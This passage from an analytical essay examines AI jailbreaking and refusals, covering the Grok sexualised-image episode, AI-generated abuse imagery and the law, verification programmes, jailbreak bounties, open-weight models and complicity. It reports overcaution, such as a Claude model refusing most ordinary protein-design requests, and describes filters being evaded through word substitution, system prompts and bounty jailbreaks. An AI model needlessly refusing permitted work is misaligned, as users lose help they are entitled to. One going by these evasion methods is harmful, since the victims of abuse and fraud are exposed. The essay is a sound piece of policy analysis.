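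Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that X made this abuse worse because users could create and post an image with a single public reply, usually in front of the victim and her followers. People previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it.

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Its *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children. CCDH projected these numbers from a random sample of 20,000 images out of some 4.6 million. The estimate for children therefore rests on about 100 images, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The 3 million is also not a count of victims, because CCDH included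 pictures of people in swimwear and didn't look at the requests, so an unknown number are pictures of invented people or of people who had asked for pictures of themselves.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in mid-January with photographs of themselves and colleagues still got sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests, often after telling it that the person hadn't consented.

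Fontana and his co-authors provide the best evidence on what happened after both restrictions, because they collected their data between 19 February and 27 March. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which it had produced an image they could still retrieve. A model flagged 2,643 conversations as containing a sexual image of a real person made without consent. After human checks, the researchers estimated that the true figure was about 1,500, or 3% of those analysed.

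Comparing that 3% with the CCDH figures can't show that X's restrictions worked, because the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted every sexualised picture, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user asked for a real person to be sexualised and got a picture that did so. Their count may also be slightly low, since they couldn't retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of those images because they were abusive.

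Users often asked for small changes to clothing or pose, which a filter that checks each request separately could easily miss. About 81% of the people targeted looked female. Celebrities made up 24% and private individuals 23%. An earlier audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana's team cites, found that users were replacing words Grok now refused with innocent-sounding ones. Some people were by then jailbreaking Grok, which had been unnecessary until X introduced restrictions.

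Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and French police searched X's Paris office. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These inquiries cover the conduct of X and xAI as well as their users' prompts.

Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish harm that takes specialist work from harm that a product makes possible "out of the box". This distinction helps the jailbreakers' defence, because critics can't blame published jailbreaks or uncensored downloads for the images Grok produced in January. But the episode also showed what can happen when a company loosens its rules, and the people harmed were mostly women who hadn't asked Grok for anything. Refusing to undress a stranger in a photograph protects the stranger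 rather than the user, so it isn't paternalism.

The episode somewhat strengthens the complaint about unaccountable power. One company decided what Grok would do to other people's photographs, and the women in them had no say. This supports outside control of companies' rules and, in this case, stricter rules.

### Who is harmed

NCMEC knows of more than 275 children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. Students also humiliate classmates with "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Hawkins and colleagues cite survey research in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The harm can last for years. Fontana's team recounts that researchers who interviewed 75 people about sexual images made or shared without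 consent heard about isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress.

#### When nobody shares the image

An offender can do great harm with a generated image without ever circulating it. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a sexual picture, so the offender generated one and used it for blackmail. The threat to publish a fake may frighten a teenager as much as the threat to publish a real photograph.

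A man who makes sexual images of a colleague, tells nobody and deletes them is a harder case, because she never finds out and so feels no distress. Under Feinberg's definition, a person is harmed when somebody sets back her interests and wrongs her, so she can be harmed without knowing it. Someone might compare the images to a private fantasy or a sketch, which few people would want the police to investigate, but secret filming is a good comparison. Most people think that a man who films a neighbour undressing has wronged her even if he never shows anyone the film.

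Unlike the film, a generated image records nothing that happened, but it can leak and be mistaken for a photograph, which the fantasy can't. The colleague can't reduce that risk herself, and it is enough to give her a reasonable objection. The ownership argument doesn't help him much, because owning the computer and the model wouldn't give him ownership of her likeness.

#### When the image depicts no real child

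A generated picture of an invented child can still involve real children. IWF reports that offenders train models on images of known victims, some of whom then realise that strangers are using images of their abuse to make more. Even ordinary image models may have been trained on abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train popular models.

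Realistic fakes also hinder police work. Investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and IWF describes offenders who claim that real evidence of abuse is AI-generated. Both problems arise regardless of how the images affect the people who view them.

Whether generated images lead to more abuse is disputed. IWF states that the material increases the risk of in-person child abuse. Others have suggested that generated images could replace real ones and so reduce abuse. Global Initiative rejects this, arguing that synthetic material could attract new offenders and increase demand for both real and generated images. In an anonymous survey of people looking for CSAM on the dark web, Insoll and colleagues (2022) found that 42% of respondents had sought contact with children online after viewing it. But the respondents chose to take part, they had mostly seen real material,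 and people already inclined to contact children may be more likely to view it. The survey gives good reason to be wary of the claim that generated images reduce abuse, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

### A US ruling on private possession

In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene generated images of minors, and with sending some to a 15-year-old boy. They said he had made more than 13,000 images with a downloadable model. Instagram had reported his account to NCMEC. A court has had to decide whether he can be punished for keeping such images at home.

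The charges in *United States v. Anderegg* rely on an obscenity law that applies even if the child doesn't exist. Prosecutors needed that law because the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban on virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that child pornography is usually banned because a real child is abused in making it. The Constitution generally doesn't protect obscene material, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects a person's right to possess it at home.

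In February 2025 Judge James Peterson applied *Stanley* and dismissed the possession charge, but the other charges stood. *Stanley* protects private possession but not production or distribution, so Anderegg could go to prison for making pictures that he had a right to keep.

The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The main obstacle to Anderegg's position is *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which let states ban the private possession of sexual images of real children, largely because demand for them leads to more abuse. Whether that reasoning covers generated images depends on whether they harm real children, and the evidence on that is disputed. Images from models trained on pictures of known victims would presumably be easier to ban than others, although a prosecutor might struggle to prove the connection.

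Judge Peterson's ruling is probably the closest Hartford's "It's my computer" argument has come to succeeding in court, though Hartford wasn't involved in the case and wasn't defending the material it concerned. The judge applied the ruling only to private possession of obscene images, and federal law separately bans images altered to show an identifiable real child. The ruling doesn't give anyone a right to publish a model that makes such images.

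### What the law covers now

| | Tools | Making an image privately | Sharing an image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **EU** | Ban on nudification and CSAM-generating systems since 2 December 2026 | Depends on the country | Countries must criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes of adults by June 2027; most but not all already ban AI-generated CSAM |
| **UK** | Offence covering tools made or adapted for CSAM | Illegal for realistic CSAM and, since February 2026, for NCII of adults | Illegal |
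| **US (federal law)** | No specific offence | Illegal for images of identifiable children and for obscene images of invented ones; no specific offence for adults | Illegal under the Take It Down Act and CSAM laws |

The **EU ban** on nudification apps is part of the AI Act and has started to apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added it through the Digital Omnibus amendment after the Grok episode. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act regulates those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, so it has little effect on somebody who runs a model at home for private purposes, whose conduct falls under national criminal law. A new EU directive on child sexual abuse would make AI-generated CSAM a crime across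 the EU, but legislators were still negotiating it in March 2026, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

**The UK** goes furthest. Its law treats a realistic generated image of child abuse like a photograph, and a newer offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an image generator designed for such material. Making an image can bring up to ten years in prison, and the tool offence up to five, though some news reports wrongly give five as the maximum for creating a realistic image. An uncensored general-purpose model isn't illegal merely because somebody could misuse it, since the tool offence applies only to things made or adapted for producing CSAM. In February 2026 the government also brought into force an offence of creating a sexual image of an adult without consent, or asking somebody else to create one.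 A man who secretly makes such images of a colleague would be guilty even if he deleted them.

British voters seem to want more. In a poll the IWF published in March 2026, 82% of adults thought the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The word "safe" is hard to disagree with, and the number might have been lower if respondents had been told what people would lose.

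The American **Take It Down Act**, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish NCII, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule addresses a failing that researchers found when they tested X's reporting system in 2024 with nude images they had created for the purpose. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images they reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations.

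The Act doesn't cover the private creation of sexual images of adults, or the models used to make them. Fontana's team cites early evidence of its effect on makers, a study of three forums for making such images, which found that the new US law hadn't reduced activity there. Even a law against private creation would be hard to enforce, because police usually learn of an image only after somebody sends or posts it. Anderegg made his images with a model on his own computer, and they came to official attention through Instagram.

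## What can someone do who thinks a refusal is wrong?

Few refusals involve abuse imagery. A novelist whose murder scene ChatGPT refuses to write, or a security tester whose request Claude blocks, can try several lawful options before a jailbreak. These options work well for some people and hardly at all for others. The better they work, the harder it is to defend jailbreaking as the only way to resist a company's rules.

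### Explaining and complaining

The easiest response is to explain the request truthfully, which isn't a jailbreak if the developer's rules allow the answer. A novelist who adds that the victim is fictional is correcting the model's mistake, unlike a fraudster who pretends to be a novelist to get something the rules forbid.

If that fails, the user can rate the reply as bad or write to the company's support staff. Neither normally leads to a ruling on the request. The developer may use the complaint when it trains a later model, but the user probably won't hear about it. Formal appeals are mostly for people who have lost their accounts. Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals, and only a small percentage of the appeals in 2025 succeeded. The totals don't show whether this is because most of the bans were right or because the reviews were cursory.

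Users can also try to get the rules changed. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is again inviting public objections, this time to the balance it struck in the October 2026 edition. Anyone can respond, but OpenAI decides which objections to accept.

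### What the companies already concede

On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic accept much of the case against paternalism. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. Mill made nearly the same distinction when he allowed others to advise and plead with a person but not to compel them.

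Constantin summarises the Spec as setting firm limits only where people need protection. That wording leaves some room for paternalism, because those people might include the user.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants Claude to have, states more explicitly that unhelpful answers have real downsides and are never automatically safe. It tells Claude not to refuse reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, lecture people who haven't asked for moral advice, or condescend to them about their ability to make their own decisions. If an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

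For requests that could endanger others, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the possible harm is so great, and grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. This reasoning is close to an argument from marginal risk, and under it the novelist would get the murder scene.

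The models don't reliably follow these documents, and OpenAI admits this about its own. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out three months after the constitution, refused most of the ordinary protein-design requests in one of Weidener and colleagues' tests. Someone who complains about over-refusal can therefore often cite the company's own documents. This is a strong argument, but it supports fixing the model more directly than it supports breaking the rules.

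### The adult mode that didn't arrive

Erotica is the clearest test of how far OpenAI will act on its principles. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. When people objected, Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

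OpenAI then delayed the launch twice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but wanted more time to get the feature right. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Another news report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), mentions concern about the social risks and the company's reputation. The Brazilian newspaper column *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotic content still applied.

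So an adult who wants erotica from ChatGPT has no setting to turn on. One user complained on OpenAI's community forum that the chatbot had said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans, although this prediction has been correct so far.

Part of the difficulty is telling adults from children. Since January 2026 OpenAI has been introducing software that estimates users' ages, and in August it began moving everyone it detects as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age, but this only restores the ordinary version. Mill exempted children from his principle of liberty, so he presumably wouldn't have objected to a separate version for teenagers. The adults complain that OpenAI has built much of what it needs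 to tell them from children and still doesn't let them choose for themselves.

### Proving a professional need

Security professionals have the best-developed alternative to jailbreaking, and they need one because defending a network often means discussing exactly how someone would attack it. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, gives the example of a user who asked Claude Code which files a worm searched and where it sent stolen passwords. The worm targeted people who use Claude Code. A filter Anthropic introduced in April 2026 blocked the question and directed the user to an application form.

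The form belongs to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the security filters for approved customers. Since October 2026 it has had three levels:

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations, and individuals with a paid account | Two days |
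| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

Applying to the programme works well for some people. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes applying to an earlier version after a similar block and being approved within a few days, though not for writing ransomware. Helton thought even that limit was more a suggestion than a firm control.

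Others can't get the access they need. A tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their credentials. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Individuals have to show government photo ID, and nearly everyone in the programme has to let Anthropic retain their data. In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic's reasons for turning organisations away included two that an honest applicant can't do much about: the legal environment it operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

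Someone whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which grew out of a programme it described in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Applicants must own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours people with an established reputation. Individuals need a paid account, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check.

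According to its help page, Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't override a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI found a technical error in its own verification process, removed access from the affected accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Approved users may still meet refusals, and those on the lower level get OpenAI's Astra model with its standard safeguards.

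These programmes resemble Mill's register of poison buyers, but the register was meant to leave innocent buyers free to buy, while Anthropic and OpenAI can turn innocent applicants away. A detailed explanation of a rejection would help criminals pass next time, so the companies have a reason to keep some of their checks secret. That doesn't explain why nobody outside the company can review a mistake. Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it rejects, which makes it hard to tell how often innocent people are turned away.

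Anthropic's programme doesn't help a protein designer, because it leaves the company's biology safeguards unchanged. The designer may do better by switching to a model that refuses less.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

Some AI companies offer jailbreak bounties, which pay people to do what the terms of service normally forbid. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new set of filters and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It chose participants from among applicants and experts it had invited, and made them sign a confidentiality agreement.

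Confidentiality stops criminals from copying a working method but, as Pliny objects, it also stops the public from learning what the testers found. Both bounties also paid participants only for showing that the model answered too much, not for showing that it refused too much.

### Switching to an open-weight model

Anyone with a suitable computer can use an open-weight model without applying for access. Some developers' licences forbid certain uses, while others, including Alibaba for many of its Qwen models, have used standard licences that permit almost any change. Removing the refusals from such a model for private use is generally legal in the United States and Britain, but laws on fraud, hacking and abuse imagery still apply.

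This works well for the novelist and for many security testers, and it avoids the argument about defying a company's rules. It requires a capable computer and some technical knowledge, and the model is usually weaker.

Testing a different model doesn't help someone who wants to study a hosted model's refusals. A researcher who suspects that ChatGPT's safeguards fail in a particular language, for example, can't find out by testing Qwen. Jailbreaking may be the only method these researchers have, and they have the strongest claim to legal protection.

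### Is jailbreaking illegal?

Jailbreaking a hosted model usually breaks a contract. OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited jailbreaks intended to produce harmful output unless the company authorises them first. The usual penalty is a closed account. Companies don't seem to sue people for jailbreaking alone. Microsoft did sue Storm-2139, but that group had used stolen logins.

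It is less clear whether a jailbreak could also be a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a police database hadn't exceeded his authorised access. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to enter that part of the system.

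By the same reasoning, a subscriber who types a jailbreak into ChatGPT is using a service they are allowed to use. But the Court left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract, and a prosecutor might argue that a safety filter is a technical barrier. In a 2024 paper on prompt attacks, Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar found the law on this question uncertain.

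Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a researcher who is looking for racist or sexual output rather than a security flaw. Britain passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 with no specific defence for good-faith research.

#### A safe harbour for testers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to close those researchers' accounts. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

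The second commitment deals with account closures, which are a more common problem than lawsuits. A company rarely needs to sue a researcher to stop their work, because it can easily close their account. The image company Midjourney closed the account of Reid Southen, a film artist who had been showing that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films.

Longpre and colleagues recognised that criminals would also claim to be researchers. They suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet people in advance, or that companies could review suspended accounts through a transparent appeals process. Either would reduce a company's power to choose its own critics. But neither would cover most people who jailbreak chatbots for fun, and researchers would lose the protection if they published a dangerous method before the company could respond.

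Progress since then has mostly been voluntary. In a 2025 paper, Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a central body to pass them to every affected company. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Researchers are still unprotected at companies that don't adopt it.

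#### Why phones got an exemption

Another worry was Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In October 2024 it rejected one for research into bias and other harmful output from AI models, although the Justice Department's computer crime section had supported protecting such work.

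The decision didn't make jailbreaking illegal. The Office accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the researchers' main obstacles were account bans, usage limits and terms of service. These come from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't have removed them.

Since 2010, over Apple's objections, phone owners have had an exemption that lets them break the lock on a phone to install lawfully obtained apps or remove unwanted ones. The Office renewed it in 2024. Defenders of AI jailbreaking sometimes cite it as a precedent. It is a good precedent for Hartford's argument from ownership, because the phone belongs to the person who alters it. An open-weight model on a home computer is similar, except that its developer usually hasn't locked it, so the owner doesn't need an exemption.

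The precedent of phone jailbreaking doesn't extend to a hosted model, because no exemption from Section 1201 would oblige OpenAI to keep serving a subscriber who jailbreaks ChatGPT. The phone exemption lets owners break the locks on their own phones but doesn't authorise anybody to distribute tools for doing so. Someone might similarly accept private jailbreaking of a model but object to publishing the method.

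### When the state writes the rule

Complaining to a company or switching models is little help if the objectionable rule comes from a government. Alien Chat, a Chinese app launched in 2023, offered an AI companion for emotional support. It ran on an overseas model, according to China Daily. Police detained its two developers in April 2024 after finding explicit content in users' conversations. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

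The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), citing court documents seen by the South China Morning Post, reports that 116,000 people had registered and 24,000 had paid by the time of the arrests. The court relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of the chats, or 29%. The sample left out users who didn't pay, so it can't show how common such chats were across the app. Membership fees came to more than 3.63 million yuan, about $520,000, according to ComplexDiscovery.

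The court concluded that the developers had deliberately built Alien Chat to produce pornography. According to Chinese reports of the judgment, the developers wrote system prompts to get past the underlying model's restrictions, so the app was technically similar to the wrappers sold to criminals. But its customers were buying conversation rather than help with fraud.

Under Mill's harm principle, the case for prison is weak if the users were adults who chose these conversations and read them in private. As far as the published reports show, the sexual text depicted no real person. Supporters of the verdict could answer that such an app may reach children, or encourage lonely people to spend money on a dependency. The risk to children justifies age checks, and possibly punishment for a company that ignores them. Worrying about dependency is paternalistic when the users are adults. Chinese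 obscenity law doesn't require prosecutors to identify a victim.

The developers appealed. A higher Shanghai court heard the case in January 2026 and adjourned it to get expert opinions on technical issues (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) adds that the judges were considering whether to appoint the experts themselves. A May 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor lists the convictions but no appeal ruling, and no ruling had been reported by early December, so the convictions are not yet known to be final.

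## Does the misuse defeat the claim of legitimate dissent?

Some people have used jailbreaks to commit crimes, but this doesn't make jailbreaking wrong in general, any more than burglary makes it wrong to learn to pick locks. A critic who condemns a novelist for jailbreaking ChatGPT to write a murder scene has to show how that act is connected to someone else's crime, or explain why the novelist should accept a refusal meant to stop other people.

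The crimes do refute the claim that refusals protect only the user. The criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations first had to get past Claude's safeguards, which were protecting those organisations. But the argument from paternalism requires only that many refusals protect nobody except the user, and no number of frauds can disprove that. Someone who argues only that adults should decide for themselves is still relying on the false claim that all refusals are like this.

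### Four acts with different responsibilities

People have used the language of resistance to defend jailbreaking a chatbot for their own harmless purposes, publishing a jailbreak, releasing an uncensored model, and selling access to criminals. Other people's crimes affect the defense of each act differently.

Philosophers who study complicity offer a way to compare them. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be at least a potential cause of the wrong. Bank robbers who act together are more than complicit, because each commits the robbery. Someone who forgives the robbers years later is probably less than complicit, because forgiving them contributes nothing to the robbery.

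*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the pair's 2013 book, sets out their account of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the result was wrong. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Contribution depends on how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether anyone could have reversed it. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. Nobody can put real numbers on these factors, but the way they combine is informative. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, and so deserves no blame whatever the other factors are. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can still deserve blame for contributing to the wrong, so "I never wanted anyone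 to commit fraud" is only a partial defence.

| Act | Contribution to other people's crimes | Can the person undo it? | Shared purpose with criminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking for harmless private use | None | Nothing to undo | None |
| Publishing a jailbreak | Saves others the work of finding one | No, but the company may block it | Usually none |
| Releasing an uncensored model | Supplies the whole tool | No | Usually none |
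| Selling access to criminals | Supplies the tool to people who want it for crime | Yes, by closing the service | Yes, if the seller advertises it for crime |

The novelist's private use contributes nothing to any fraud, so foreseeable misuse by others is no reason to object to it. One exception would be a novelist who got the scene by subscribing to a service such as Kriminal, because the subscription would help keep a criminal business running.

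Anyone who posts a working jailbreak can expect fraudsters to read it. The best defence of posting it is the argument from exposure, which has a long tradition in computer security. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two schools of thought in that field. Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws to force defenders to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the affected company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish.

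Full disclosure makes most sense when readers can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the faulty program. That rarely applies to a jailbreak. The person at risk may be an accounts clerk who has never heard of it and couldn't do anything about it. Pliny could reply that responsible disclosure doesn't work either if companies can't fix what they are told about. But in that case, publishing the jailbreak can't force a fix either. The public would still have an interest in knowing that the safeguards are weak, but independent testers could confirm that without publishing the prompt.

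The doctrine of double effect, a principle about harm that people foresee but don't intend, leads to the same difficulty. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, lists the doctrine's four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must outweigh the bad. A publisher who sincerely wants to expose weak safeguards probably meets the first three. The dispute is over the fourth, because the prompt itself adds fairly little good to a report of the failure.

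**Releasing an uncensored model.** The argument from ownership is incomplete here, because owning a computer doesn't settle what its owner may give to strangers. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines the view that scientists may ignore how others will use their work. One of his everyday examples is a firm that makes household chemicals, which should consider whether customers will turn them into illegal drugs. The firm's innocent intentions may weaken this duty but don't remove it. Someone who releases an uncensored model is in much the same position, except that the firm can turn away a suspicious customer, while someone who offers a public download generally can't.

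The best reply is that responsibility can be divided, with developers building models, hosting sites removing the worst ones and police catching criminals. Douglas considers this the most promising excuse for ignoring misuse, but thinks it justifies very little. The excuse is especially weak when a hosting site can remove a page but not the copies people have already made. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the effects of their work, cites interviews in which contributors to open-source deepfake software felt unable to control what others did with it. They were probably right, but developers who will lose control after release have more reason to think about misuse beforehand.

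Considering misuse won't always lead a developer to withhold a model. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) argues that no single rule suits every case, because both the harms and the benefits vary. An uncensored model from 2023 that writes erotica and poor code is very different from an altered version of a 2026 model that can break into company networks. Happe and colleagues suggest withholding a hacking tool if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it helps defenders. Developers can also take precautions short of withholding a model. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo (2024) argues that developers of civilian AI can reasonably foresee its use in conflicts, and recommends testing, watermarks in the model's weights, and monitoring. Testing and watermarks might be useful for a model that people run at home, but monitoring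 is not much use there.

None of this shows that governments should ban such releases. Douglas distinguishes between whether scientists should consider misuse and whether the state should interfere with them, and a person can have a legal right to publish something they ought to keep private. Bans can also restrict people they weren't meant to stop. In 2013 an amendment extended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, to software for breaking into computers. According to Happe and colleagues, security researchers objected that the rules would obstruct routine work such as sharing information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement the original wording, and negotiators later narrowed it.

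The seller who promised WormGPT's customers "all sorts of illegal stuff" shared their criminal purpose, so he deserves blame under both terms of the formula. None of the four arguments for dissent helps him. The sellers who took money from Lin's team and sent nothing committed fraud themselves, but they may be less complicit in other people's crimes, since a product that never arrives can't help anyone else commit fraud.

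A less blameworthy act may do more damage. WormGPT closed within about two months, whereas an uncensored model released with good intentions could circulate for years.

### Restricting everybody to stop a few

Most people who meet a refusal presumably mean no harm, but a rule that restricts them to protect others is not necessarily paternalist. Dworkin's *Paternalism* reserves the term "impure paternalism" for cases where the protected people could choose to avoid the harm. Fraud is not such a case, since its victims pay only because someone has lied about what the payment is for. So if a rule against fraudulent letters also stops a novelist, it is too broad rather than paternalist.

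This means that some of the refusals defenders of jailbreaking might want to call paternalist are not. Refusals with mixed motives are also excluded, because *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an interference as paternalist only if its sole reason is the good of the person it affects.

Defenders can reasonably reply that a company could point to some risk to a third party in almost every case. Dworkin noticed courts doing something similar. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might need public support, and Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious. A better test might be whether the danger to others would justify the refusal by itself. If it wouldn't, the company still needs the paternalist reason, and the objection to paternalism still applies.

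Where a refusal does protect others, the question is how much the harmless majority should have to give up. Dworkin's discussion of working hours suggests one answer. Employees might all benefit from a 40-hour limit, though each would gain by working longer while the rest obeyed it. Making everyone obey the limit then gives them something they want as a group. The novelist could be in a similar position if they also receive scam letters and want chatbots to refuse to write them.

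The charge of free riding fails against a novelist who jailbreaks a model privately. If every employee ignored the limit on hours, the limit would achieve nothing, but if every harmless user privately got past a refusal, there would be no more fraud than before. The charge is much stronger against someone who publishes the method, because fraudsters can then use it too.

The comparison with working hours also exposes a weakness in the companies' position. Dworkin thought that rational people would accept some restrictions in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own bad judgement, but he had elected representatives in mind, and OpenAI's users didn't elect the people who set its rules. People also have no reason to agree to refusals that protect no one. Narrower rules may be hard to achieve. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models in which those that refused harmful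 requests more often also tended strongly to refuse harmless ones more often (a correlation of 0.89). But Weidener's team found models that did better than others on both counts, so some over-refusal is avoidable.

### How much harm does a refusal prevent?

Whether a broad rule is worth its cost depends partly on marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it when a developer releases a model's weights:

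1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In two preliminary assessments, they judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for NCII. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, and defenders could also use AI. For NCII, an adapted model let people with no special skill make sexual images of a specific person, and there was no good defence. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, some of which ran on a phone, but feasible and justified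 to act against models adapted for NCII.

Their assessment of hacking is out of date. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By autumn 2026 attackers were running AI agents on open models, though the NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than new ones. The six steps are still useful because applying them to new evidence can lead to a different conclusion.

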